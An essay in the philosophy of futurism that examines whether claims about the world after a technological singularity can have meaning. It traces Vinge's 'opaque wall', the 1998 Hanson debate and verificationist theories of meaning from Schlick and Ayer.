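# Whether claims about an unknowable future can mean anything

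## What is meant by an unknowable future

The technological singularity is a supposed point in the future, usually the arrival of superhuman intelligence, after which human models of what comes next stop working. In the best-known account, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reported that writers in his genre had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". People read this image either weakly, to mean that life past the wall is harder to understand than earlier change was, or strongly, to mean that nobody on this side can know anything about it. Critics of the strong reading reply that anyone who holds it is not entitled to say what is behind the wall, or even that anything is. Judging that reply requires care with the word "unknowable", which the people who made the idea famous did not always use in the same sense.

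### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed, in his one-sentence paraphrase, to be approaching an "essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. The paraphrase describes an end to those affairs and contains no claim about what anyone could know. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to ordinary progress, without superhuman minds.

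The British statistician I. J. Good brought superhuman minds into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. The usual word now is superintelligence, which means a mind, artificial or otherwise, that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the twentieth century ended. Nobody did, so at least one claim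 about superintelligence was definite enough to turn out false.

Vinge connected the word "singularity" with superintelligent machines. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". A blogger who signs himself Socrates (2012), in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, takes it to be the first use of the term in its present technological sense. Vinge made the fuller statement in a 1993 essay for a symposium sponsored in part by NASA. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, dates the idea's popularity from that essay.

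Vinge's essay argues by analogy. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each trial has to happen in the world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge concluded that minds able to run such trials at much higher speeds would open a period as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He saw four ways to create such minds (computers, computer networks, very close human-computer interfaces, and biological improvement of the brain) and expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded".

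Vinge expected a limit to what humans could foresee partly because future minds might be better than human minds as well as faster. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at enormous speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would add up to any human insight. Humans might be able to follow a weakly superhuman mind's thoughts if these were recorded and slowed down, but they may not be able to follow a strongly superhuman mind's thoughts at any speed.

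The wall began as a problem of craft for writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in some detail what technology may do. They had once been able to set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now careful extrapolation ran into the unknowable "soon". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthumans, meaning successors to present humans, biological or artificial, with capacities far outside the human range. By 1993 even interplanetary empires did. In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* ten years later, Vinge (2013) admitted that his colleagues have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. A novelist needs scenes with characters whose motives a reader can share. Writing them takes far more than knowing one or two true things about a period, so a writer can fail at it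 without being wholly ignorant.

Vinge did state the strong reading outright. In *Singular Visionary*, a mid-1990s interview with the *Wired* editor Kelly (2010), he explained the name by saying that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Yet when Kelly then offered him an imaginary round-trip ticket to any time, he chose fifty years ahead. He reasoned that he would see the singularity if it had happened, and would probably learn why if it had not. So even for him, the unknowable was something a visitor could learn about and perhaps report back on. The essay also treats unknowability loosely. It offers "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", among them human extinction and a world in which minds of human grade survive as components of larger ones. In the notes of 2003, Vinge adds that a "soft takeoff", a transition lasting decades or more, would be much more open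 to planning than a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours, but such planning requires some idea of what one is planning for.

### Two pictures borrowed from physics

A singularity, in mathematics, is a point where a quantity in a model becomes infinite or undefined. Whether a model of growth contains one depends on its equation. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple case in which knowledge X grows at the rate

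X′(t) = g · X(t)^φ

where g is a constant and φ (phi) sets how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the search for more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date, however distant. If φ is greater than 1, X reaches infinity at a definite moment. Take φ = 2 and a starting value X₀. The solution is

X(t) = X₀ / (1 − g·X₀·t)

and the bottom of the fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(g·X₀). With X₀ = 1 and g = 0.05 a year, knowledge has doubled after ten years, stands at twenty times its starting value after nineteen, and is infinite at year twenty. Exponential growth with the same constants would not even have tripled by then.

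Physicists do not think such an infinity exists in the world. The astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017), in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, gives the example of the early model of the atom, in which electrons circled a nucleus as planets circle the sun. A circling electron radiates energy, so according to the model it should crash into the nucleus in far less than a second, with the distance going to zero and the attraction to infinity. Physicists concluded that the model was wrong, not that atoms were singularities, and over some decades they replaced it with quantum theory. Hut likewise takes the singularity at the centre of a black hole as a sign of a theory that nobody has yet.

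Hut raises this against talk of a technological singularity, which he regards as the error of extending exponential curves past the range where they hold. The objection is sound against anyone who expects infinite progress, though Sandberg finds few people who do. Vinge's claim that the old models must be discarded is close to what Hut himself thinks a singularity indicates. Hut's example weakens the strong reading for a different reason. After the planetary model of the atom failed, a better theory described atoms very well, so the failure of one model doesn't settle whether another could replace it.

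An event horizon, unlike a singularity, is the boundary around a black hole from inside which no light or other signal escapes. General relativity still gives finite answers at the horizon and describes what happens to a traveller who falls through. If the black hole is large enough, the traveller would notice nothing special at the crossing. People outside can't observe the interior because of where they are, and a new theory would not change that. Comparing the future to a singularity therefore suggests that better theories might let us know it, whereas comparing it to a horizon suggests that we can have quite good theoretical knowledge of it but could observe it only by changing our position. The horizon comparison has a weakness when applied to time, because no signal reaches us from next Tuesday either. If the lack of signals made a future unknowable, all of it would be unknowable, and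 the arrival of superintelligence would make no difference.

Physicists had linked singular points with failures of prediction long before von Neumann. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* describes how James Clerk Maxwell, in the nineteenth century, wrote of "singular points" at which an imperceptible push decides a large outcome, as when a rock is balanced on a mountainside or a little word starts a war. He thought prediction "becomes impossible" there, even though the two valleys into which the rock may roll are in plain view. Ulam's report of von Neumann is the earliest known use of the singularity picture for technology. Writers often credit Vinge with the horizon picture, usually without citing a source. His 1983 *Omni* piece compares the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center" of a black hole, which is the singularity rather than the horizon, and his 1993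 essay mentions neither black holes nor horizons. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used "Event Horizon" as the label for one of three schools of thought about the singularity. Vinge was his main example of that school, which may be why the phrase became associated with Vinge. Who first compared superintelligence to an event horizon remains unclear.

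### What the word has come to cover

By the late 1990s, "singularity" stood for several ideas that need not go together. In a 1998 debate over Vinge's concept, Bostrom separated very fast technological progress, the creation of superintelligence, and unpredictability. He asked whether, if the first two arrived and the future turned out to be predictable, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. Around the same time, Sandberg distinguished a transcension, in which people turn into something wholly different; an inflection point, where growth along an S-shaped curve begins to slow; and a prediction horizon, the time after which a given observer's forecasts are no better than guesses.

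Sandberg's later survey lists nine meanings, from accelerating change to infinite progress, and only one of them, the prediction horizon, is defined by what anybody can foresee. Some of the others conflict with it. In Yudkowsky's account, the strong form of the accelerating-change school holds that technology follows smooth curves and that one can therefore predict it fairly well, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's wall. Other writers leave unknowability out. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the term as a chain of events by which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. The SF Encyclopedia keeps the older sense and describes technology as accelerating "off the map".

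The word "singularity" is in heavy use again, mostly among people who run AI companies. In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June he wrote in an essay, "The Gentle Singularity", that humanity was already past the event horizon. In July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity", though he added that it was all one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year.

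This usage involves little unknowability. An exponential curve has no singular point and is about the easiest curve to extend. Altman's essay also makes forecasts for particular years, which would be unjustified if the future were unknowable. The January remark draws on a real feature of event horizons, that a traveller can cross one without noticing, but the doubt it expresses is about where the boundary lies. Vinge had allowed for such doubt in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), which describes a soft takeoff that takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. Altman and Clark use "singularity" for a period of very fast change, which requires at most the weak reading.

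### Four kinds of not knowing

The strong reading draws some of its force from words that sound alike and mean different things.

- An event is *unpredictable* if nobody can forecast it from what is known now, even if everybody will understand it afterwards. The winning number in Saturday's lottery is an example.
- A fact is *unknowable* if some stated group of knowers could never come to know it. What your great-grandmother was thinking at noon on her tenth birthday, if she told no one and left no trace of it, is unknowable to you. She knew it perfectly well, which is why the group has to be named.
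- Something is *inconceivable* to a thinker who lacks the concepts for it and could not acquire them. A dog may see the house, the bank's letter and its owner's worried face, but it will never have the idea of a mortgage.
- Something is *inexpressible* in a language whose words cannot convey it. A person who knows exactly how coffee smells may be quite unable to tell someone who has never smelled it.

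A future can be unknowable in one of these senses but not in another. When the suitcase comes out, the dog may correctly expect its owner to leave, even though it cannot conceive of air travel. So a creature can sometimes predict what it cannot conceive. Conversely, people can easily conceive of a lottery result that nobody can predict. Even if posthumans would have thoughts no human could think, humans might still be able to predict some things about them.

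### Four complaints

People also confuse different objections to claims about an unknowable future. One critic may call the sentence "In the year 3000 posthumans will keep gardens" empty, meaning that nobody has said what would make it true. If "garden" can mean anything that posthumans turn out to do, this critic is right, and the solution is to say what counts as a garden.

Someone may also grant that a sentence about the future has meaning but deny that it is true or false yet. Some philosophers, following Aristotle's discussion of whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow, hold that statements about an open future become true or false only when events settle the matter. This is a view about time, so it applies as much to tomorrow's weather as to the year 3000, and it presupposes that we know what would settle the matter.

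A prediction can have excellent support even if no one now alive can check it directly. For example, astronomers can calculate eclipses in the year 3000 from well-tested laws of motion. This answers a third possible objection, that nobody can test the claim because nobody now living expects to be there to look.

Unlike the claim about the eclipse, the claim about posthuman gardens is unanchored speculation, meaning that no evidence, law or stated assumption supports it or could count against it. Critics often object that such claims are both unsupported and empty, but the two objections are incompatible. Someone who objects that there is no evidence for posthuman gardens has understood the sentence well enough to know what evidence would look like. A critic of claims about the far side of Vinge's wall therefore has to choose between the objections, because asking for evidence makes sense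 only if the claims have a meaning. If they only lack support, someone may still find it.

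## The argument that the concept is empty

A critic who calls claims about the future beyond Vinge's wall empty has more to prove than one who calls them unsupported. "Posthumans will treat us kindly" looks like an ordinary sentence, so the critic needs an argument to show that it means nothing. The usual argument starts from a common definition of the singularity.

1. The singularity is the point after which our understanding fails.
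2. A claim about the time after that point has content only if we understand what would make it true.
3. By step 1, we do not understand what would make any such claim true.
4. So no claim about the time after the point has content.

If this argument works, many claims besides those about posthuman gardens have no content. These include "the change will be good" and "the change will be terrible". They also include "nothing will ever be the same", which sounds cautious but still describes an unknowable future.

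### Trouble with the first step

Step 1 is itself a claim about the time after the point. Our understanding can fail then only if that time is a certain way, for instance full of minds we can't follow. By step 4, no claim about that time has content. So anyone who accepts the conclusion has to give up step 1, the premise that led to it.

A definition doesn't guarantee that anything fits it, so replying that step 1 is only a definition doesn't help much. Anybody can define "the largest prime number", but Euclid proved that there is none. To apply the word "singularity" to the actual future, a speaker has to add that there will be a point after which our understanding fails, and that is an assertion about what comes afterwards.

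The critic can use step 1 without believing it, to show that her opponent's own definition leaves him with nothing to say. But then she can't claim step 4 as a discovery about the distant future. She has shown only that one definition defeats itself, and a sentence about the year 3000 may be meaningful once everyone drops that definition.

Step 3 is also less secure than it looks, because people can fail to understand a thing in different ways. A patient may understand none of her surgeon's explanation and still know exactly what would make "You will walk by Christmas" true. Step 1 supports step 3 only if we lack even that kind of knowledge, so that the future is inconceivable to us as well as hard to predict or explain. Bostrom made a similar distinction in 1998. He wrote that we might know in the abstract what posthumans were doing and have no intuitive idea what it would be like to live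 among them, but that this kind of inscrutability would not stop us from usefully predicting much of what they do.

### The debate of 1998

Bostrom was contributing to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson had organised. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stay on one topic long enough for anybody to examine it. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea, and 13 did. Vinge answered them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. In Vinge's experience, most people who doubted the singularity doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, but he noticed that this group most often criticised his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

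Some members of the list did hold the strong reading, or at least sounded as if they did. In July, Hanson had told two of them that they seemed to think nobody could know anything about the period, and so nobody should try. As a counterexample, he offered a paper of his own with mathematical predictions derived from first principles. Clemmensen (1998), one of the two, replied in *Re: The Singularity* that the paper was well reasoned but rested on "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would be built and what it would want. That objection is fair, but it does not support step 4, because a person who finds an assumption reasonable has understood it.

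Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of "singularity", because it "really does tend to create a mental block". He also pointed out that the claim is strong, since it means both that we know very little about the world after the singularity and that nobody now could come to know more. If so, he added, we would have no reason to try to steer. Yet his own wording of the claim, which Tyler quotes in *The Singularity is Nonsense*, is that beyond the point "we can predict nothing, except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". If physics still holds after the singularity, then "no posthuman will send a message faster than light" has content, and step 4 is false as it stands. The exception doesn't rescue claims that the change will be good or terrible, since physics has nothing to do with whether an outcome is good.

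Hanson took the phrase "mental block" further. He wrote that the word "unknowable" was stopping a great many smart people from thinking seriously beyond a certain point, and that many of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked anyone who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans. He also repeated a remark of Sandberg's, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick had quoted at more length. Sandberg thought too many discussions of the transcension ended by announcing that we cannot predict anything about the world after the singularity, which stopped inquiry just as "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers. Sandberg worried that it also left people feeling helpless.

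The comparison is good up to a point, since "It is God's will" fits a rich harvest and a failed one equally well, and "we cannot know" fits any posthuman future. But both remarks are about a habit of ending conversations, and a true statement can end a conversation too. A doctor who tells a family that nothing more can help may be right. Bostrom, Hanson and Sandberg showed that believing the strong reading has serious consequences if it is false.

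Hanson made a better argument, almost in passing. Vinge had come to think that the future would be strange by applying present-day concepts of mind to future beings. He had asked what would happen to a self that someone could copy or merge, or to good and evil among minds without fixed boundaries. His case that the future was unknowable therefore depended on knowing something about it. Hanson himself thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", with no sharp horizon.

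The physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and pointed out that predictions are rarely certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the news could give Clinton a very high probability. Nielsen considered a future predictable to the extent that we have grounds for assigning unequal probabilities to its possible outcomes. It would be wholly unpredictable only if we had to treat every outcome as equally likely. He called it ridiculous to say this of a world dominated by superhuman machines, since we could at least exclude some possibilities. He also divided Vinge's conception into separate hypotheses: that machines will come to dominate every area in which human superiority has mattered, that we will be unable to make predictions if they do, and that predicting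 is pointless anyway because technology will achieve whatever physics allows. He thought the first highly questionable and the others far too pessimistic.

To treat all possibilities as equally likely, as Nielsen's account does, one must first list them, and the probabilities depend on the list. Someone who divides the future into "humans survive" and "humans die out" gives survival one chance in two. If she splits the first into "humans survive and govern themselves" and "humans survive as dependants", and treats the three as equal, survival rises to two in three. So complete ignorance, in this sense, can't even be stated without a good deal of description, a consequence Nielsen did not draw. A defender of the strong reading could reply that past the wall we can't write the list. But that defender is claiming that the future is inconceivable, which is not what Nielsen means by unpredictability.

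Yudkowsky's contribution came closest to following the strong reading, and it shows how hard that is to do. He answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question, when asked what life would be like after the singularity, but he answered "Yes" when asked whether the singularity was a good thing. He admitted that he could not model it, but argued that superintelligent beings would be better than we are at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. He later became known for warning that superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe. Step 4 would rule out both views, because both are claims about what happens after the singularity.

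### Vinge's replies

Vinge conceded a good deal. He reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arise if technical progress continues for another few years, and that its existence would yield "forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This was the "mild form" of the claim, which he still found very credible. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds at least in some general way.

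He did not entirely give up the stronger claim. He wrote that his intuition still made him "support the strong version", although over the past five or ten years he had come to find a "more level-headed view" more plausible. As an example of what that view might describe, he sketched a superhuman whose conscious part is no deeper than a person, but which has extraordinarily good intuition because a vast organisation underneath does most of the work. He called this "fairly imaginable". He also attached an essay he had written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996 as one "possible flavor of unknowability", adding "[sic]" and a smiling face. In it he calls the post-human world beyond human knowing "in a sense", and then describes that world at some length, with minds that join together for hard problems and afterwards break up into smaller souls. The "[sic]" and smiling face suggest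 that he saw the difficulty of describing what he had called unknowable.

Hanson (1998) wrote in *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him that he had never meant "unknowable" literally, though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. This reading was perhaps too charitable, since Vinge had just said that he supported the strong version. Vinge also kept using the word, or something close to it. Brand's summary of a later talk, *Vernor Vinge*, still describes the other side of the transformation as "unknowable".

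Hanson then asked what remained of the idea. Most thoughtful people would agree, he wrote, that if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology for another billion years, we can hardly envision what they will become. Vinge seemed to think that the same transformation could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. That timing was the radical part, and Hanson wanted an analysis of it. As far as he could tell, Vinge's case rested on the idea that progress speeds up with processor speed. Hanson objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster, and that in the last century computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a list member, replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers might still be too weak to make a difference. Whoever was right, the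 claim about timing had content, because evidence could count for or against it.

Vinge did not take up the invitation. In the posts that Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) exchanged on the list, he repeated his two points and added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted". He liked to speculate about that environment, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle"). He had thought that Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion, but it now seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson complained that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast the changes would come were not part of the concept, and that Vinge was not willing to defend them.

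### A dilemma

The debate left anyone who wants to use the idea with two unattractive readings. On the strong one, nobody can say anything about the time after the singularity, not even that it will be strange. The weak one allows claims about that time, but reduces the idea to the point that a world with superhuman minds will be harder to understand than the steam engine was, which few people would deny.

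Vinge and his commentators could not keep to the strong reading. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote that a few people might pass beyond our horizon, but insisted in the same comment that they would not travel faster than light and would need the rest of us for physical power. Vinge disagreed about the power because he expected such beings to have their own infrastructure quite soon. Each man understood the other, even though they were discussing a future that was supposed to be unknowable. Interview remarks in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, apparently Vinge's, go further. The speaker says that emotions will probably survive, perhaps spread across several identities, and that art will feel new again for a while, because no Homer or Shakespeare will already have done the work that requires more than human ability.

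A view isn't false just because people who hold it are inconsistent. A more disciplined believer could predict that superintelligence will arrive and say nothing about the following day. But she would need a reason for stopping there and not a week earlier or a century later. If her reason is that minds far better than ours will be at work by then, she has made a claim about that day, and if she gives no reason, her cutoff is arbitrary.

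Transpolitica tries to keep unpredictability in the definition while avoiding this result. It argues that we can reasonably expect superintelligent beings to have ideas and intentions that we can't now conceive, so uncertainty about what will happen is consistent with expecting profound changes. This is right. Parents expecting their first child, for example, know that their lives will change enormously, though they can't say how. But "the changes will be profound" is a claim about the far side, so Transpolitica's good answer to step 4 depends on giving up the strong reading.

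The weak reading has better prospects than Hanson's summary suggests, provided that somebody fills it in. "It will be harder to understand" is vague in the way that "it will be colder up there" is vague, and the cure is to say how much colder and at what height. Nielsen's account of predictability supplies a measure of sorts. For a question with several possible answers, each with a probability p, information theorists measure uncertainty in bits:

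H = −Σ p · log₂ p

For a yes-or-no question, H is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Suppose an expert is 90 per cent sure of her answer to a question about the world in ten years. Her uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. If she learns that superintelligence will arrive in the meantime, and her confidence drops to 60 per cent, her uncertainty rises to about 0.97 bits. She still leans one way, so the strong reading is false for this question, but she has lost nearly all of what she thought she knew. A weak reading that included numbers like these would be useful, for instance to a government relying on her forecast.

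The claim that we would understand less also has more content when it comes with a reason. Vinge's distinction between faster minds and better ones matters because historians might eventually catch up with minds that were only faster. Yudkowsky asked for more of this kind of explanation. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that debates about Vinge's idea come down either to how a specific AI would behave, "which is an argument about real things", or to a battle of analogies, which nobody can win.

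Another way out is to define the singularity by its cause rather than by our ignorance. Vinge himself wrote in his essay, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Muehlhauser and Salamon are stricter, and for an intelligence explosion they require "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans". Under a definition like this, step 1 becomes the hypothesis that *if* a superintelligence appears, our understanding will fail. This also answers Bostrom's old puzzle. If the world after superintelligence turns out to be predictable, a singularity will still have happened, but Vinge will have been wrong about its nature.

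The new definition only partly escapes the argument. A critic can still put the hypothesis back in and run steps 2 to 4 as before, so the definition doesn't prove that claims about the far side have content. But she now has to show that superintelligence would defeat our understanding, which the old definition let her assume. Even if she succeeds, some claims keep their content because they follow from the new definition. One is that after the point there is, at least for a moment, a mind that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. We know what would make that true because we do those tasks ourselves.

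Tyler also objects to this kind of definition. He argues that there is no single level of human intelligence, because people differ widely, and machines already far exceed us at some things while lagging at others. He concludes that machines will overtake us gradually and that no single date will mark the change. This makes the boundary blurred, but a term with a blurred boundary can still have a meaning. We all know what "bald" means, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

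### Weather, markets and moving horizons

Critics of the weak reading also object that unpredictability is common. Stock prices are hard to predict more than a few hours ahead, and weather more than a week or so ahead. If a singularity is just a point beyond which forecasts fail, then the stock market always has one a few hours away, and we never reach it. People also failed to foresee the great qualitative changes of the past. Hardly anyone in the 1440s, when Gutenberg was developing his press, can have pictured a society in which most people read.

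Tyler puts down the limits of prediction to chaos, the tendency of small uncertainties in a starting state to grow into large ones. A simple model shows what such a limit is like. If the error in a forecast doubles every d days, starts at size e and makes the forecast useless once it reaches size E, then the forecast lasts for

T = d · log₂(E/e)

days. With invented figures, let the error double every two days and let the forecast become useless when the error has grown 128-fold. This takes seven doublings, so the horizon is fourteen days away. Measuring the starting state twice as accurately buys only two more days. Here we have a prediction horizon with a known cause and a rough date, and nothing beyond it is meaningless. "It will rain in Bergen on 3 March 2050" is hopeless as a forecast and entirely clear as a sentence. Weather is therefore a plain counterexample to anyone who would slide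 from "we can't predict it" to "we can't say anything about it".

Tyler also concludes that there is no single point in the future at which prediction breaks down. Some things are unpredictable over a few seconds and others are highly predictable over billions of years, so each question has its own horizon. He is surely right, but his point also suggests how the weak reading could avoid triviality. Somebody might claim that many horizons now at different distances, such as those for wages, population and the causes of war, will all move to about the same date because one cause will upset them all. Nobody claims this about the weather, and it could easily turn out to be false. The claim is useful even as a forecast that prediction will fail, just as people can prepare for both rain and sun when a forecaster says that her models agree until Thursday and disagree completely afterwards.

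Another member of the list, Sullivan (1998), answered the triviality objection differently in *Re: The Singularity*. He agreed that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, but said this was not what worried Vinge. Novelists expect their projections to be wrong, but they are in trouble when they can't project at all, and Vinge was worried about "being unable to imagine possibilities at all". With the stock market, we know the possibilities, since the price will go up, go down or stay the same. This separates Vinge's idea from everyday uncertainty, but it relies again on the claim that the future is inconceivable. Sullivan himself thought that we could imagine lots of possibilities, and that we would probably be able to understand an explanation of whatever happened.

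The list's final contribution on this came from Mitchell Porter, who announced that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity "by the expedient of listing various possibilities and flipping a coin". One of his results was that a superintelligence really would be fundamentally incomprehensible to human beings. Porter's joke is about evidence, but it also counts against step 4, because flipping a coin can only decide between claims that already differ in content.

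Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators, wanted to replace the word "singularity" with "Concept Horizon", because a horizon belongs to an observer, has many possible points of entry and moves away as one approaches. He pointed out that every prediction has an observer, who estimates chosen quantities for a certain time ahead. He thought that for most people the singularity, in the sense of unpredictability, had already arrived, since nobody had a relevant model of the tangle of ideas and technologies that drives civilisation. Michael Lorrey reached a similar view on the list. He argued that people who improve their own minds will see further as they go, so the singularity will always be in the future.

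Chislenko's proposal corrects a fault in step 1, which refers to "our" understanding without specifying whose it is. Once we name the observer, the argument shows at most that certain speakers don't understand the claims they are making. A claim about what lies beyond the horizon might be unintelligible to me but clear to someone who lives closer to it or whose mind has been enhanced. However, the concept then no longer involves superintelligence. It reduces to the familiar idea that everyone has a horizon, a medieval farmer as much as a software engineer.

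Vinge partly agreed. He accepted that a person who became more than human would properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons, recorded in Finney and colleagues' posts. First, "the innate flexibility of the human mind" could accommodate past horizons, but he thought this change would very likely be greater, on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, a horizon suggests that the same traveller arrives on the other side. One could describe a four-celled embryo's growth into a child as mere enhancement, but the change is so large that calling it a horizon seems out of place.

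The point about flexibility matters more to the argument. The limit it describes applies to all humans as they now are, and the claim would be that no amount of teaching could bring an unaltered human to understand certain things about the posthuman world. This claim is neither trivial nor self-defeating on its face. By his own account, Vinge had only intuitions and analogies to support it.

### Which step to give up

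Someone who doubts the conclusion can challenge the argument at several points, most directly at step 2. Anyone who uses this step may be assuming, without saying so, that a claim has content only if we can check it. If understanding what would make a sentence true requires much less than being able to find out whether it is true, the step loses most of its force.

Others defend step 1 against the charge that it undermines itself. Perhaps one can state a limit to knowledge purely as a fact about the knower, without making any claim about what lies beyond it. This defense would answer one objection to the strong reading, but it would also restore the critic's argument. Whether step 1 is true is a separate question that depends on whether there could be minds or facts that no human could come to understand, as Vinge intuitively believed.

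Someone can grant that we could never follow a superior mind's thoughts and still dispute the move from step 1 to step 3. We may be able to foresee some results of a new idea or a clever action without being able to foresee the idea or action itself, in which case our understanding only partly fails.

Rejecting the argument at any of these points shows only that claims about the far side can have content. The claims in Porter's coin toss could have content too, so we would still need a way to tell which claims have any support. If the argument is sound for at least some possibilities beyond our concepts, many people would add an unstated fifth step, that what nobody can describe can't matter to anything we decide today. That step needs its own argument, because people sometimes prepare for trouble without knowing what kind it will be.

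## Whether a claim must be checkable to have meaning

Step 2 of the critic's argument applies to claims about what lies beyond Vinge's wall only if understanding what would make a sentence true requires knowing how somebody could check it. That assumption comes from verificationism, the view that a factual sentence has meaning only if some possible observation bears on its truth. The Vienna Circle, a group of scientifically minded philosophers who met in the 1920s and 1930s, used it to attack metaphysics. A critic who wants to show that "posthumans will treat us kindly" is nonsense, and not merely a guess, is unlikely to find a stronger theory.

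### A test for nonsense

Moritz Schlick, who led the Vienna Circle, wrote that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." In *Meaning and Verification*, he imagines a friend asking him to take her to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. He knows every word, but there is no rule for combining numbers with colours in this way, so he can't tell which skies would satisfy her. She can give her request a meaning by supplying a rule, such as a physical measure of how clear the sky is. Schlick thought Einstein had given "simultaneous" a meaning in the same way, by describing an experiment to establish whether two distant events happen at the same time.

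Schlick required only that verification be logically possible. No one had to have carried it out, and when people asked him how anyone could verify a statement about the future, he answered that waiting "is a perfectly legitimate method of verification". The laws of nature didn't have to permit the test either. We have to know what a sentence means before we can investigate whether circumstances allow us to test it, so he concluded that facts about those circumstances can't decide whether it has a meaning.

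The English philosopher A. J. Ayer brought the theory to a wide public in 1936 with *Language, Truth and Logic*. He held that a sentence is factually significant to a person only if that person knows what observations would lead him to accept or reject it. No rocket of the time could take Ayer to the far side of the moon, but he knew what he would look for there, so he counted "there are mountains on the farther side of the moon" as meaningful. He contrasted this with a remark by the philosopher F. H. Bradley, that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". The Absolute was Bradley's name for reality as a single whole, and Ayer could think of no observation that would help to settle whether it evolves.

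Ayer called a statement verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. He rejected the strong sense as a test of meaning because it would rule out all statements about the past, as well as general claims like "arsenic is poisonous", which cover more cases than anyone could examine. He also rejected conclusive refutation as a test, since one can always blame a failed prediction on some unnoticed circumstance. So he settled for the weak sense, asking only whether any observation would be relevant to a statement's truth.

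This is already lenient toward claims about posthumans. Someone who says posthumans will keep gardens, and explains what she means by a garden, has told us what to look for in the year 3000. If she refuses to count anything as evidence against her, Ayer would ask her for what he called a "dictionary", a set of definitions linking her words to things people could observe. Physicists can provide one for "electron". This request is the most useful part of his theory, and we can make it without accepting the rest.

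### Church's three sentences

Ayer admitted that "relevant" was "uncomfortably vague". He first tried to make it precise by saying that a statement has meaning if, together with other premises, it entails some observation-statement that those premises don't entail on their own. An observation-statement records an actual or possible observation, such as "this is white". In the introduction to the 1946 edition, Ayer conceded that every statement passes this test. Even nonsense passes if it has the grammar of a statement, because a suitable premise can always be added. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "this is white", which the second premise doesn't entail alone.

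He therefore restricted the premises that may help:

- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation-statement, or if together with one or more observation-statements it entails a further one that they don't entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises don't entail alone. Each of the other premises must be analytic (true by the meanings of its words), directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

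Every meaningful statement that isn't analytic must now satisfy one of these conditions. The statement about whiteness and laziness can no longer be used as an added premise, because it satisfies neither condition unless "the Absolute is lazy" has already satisfied one.

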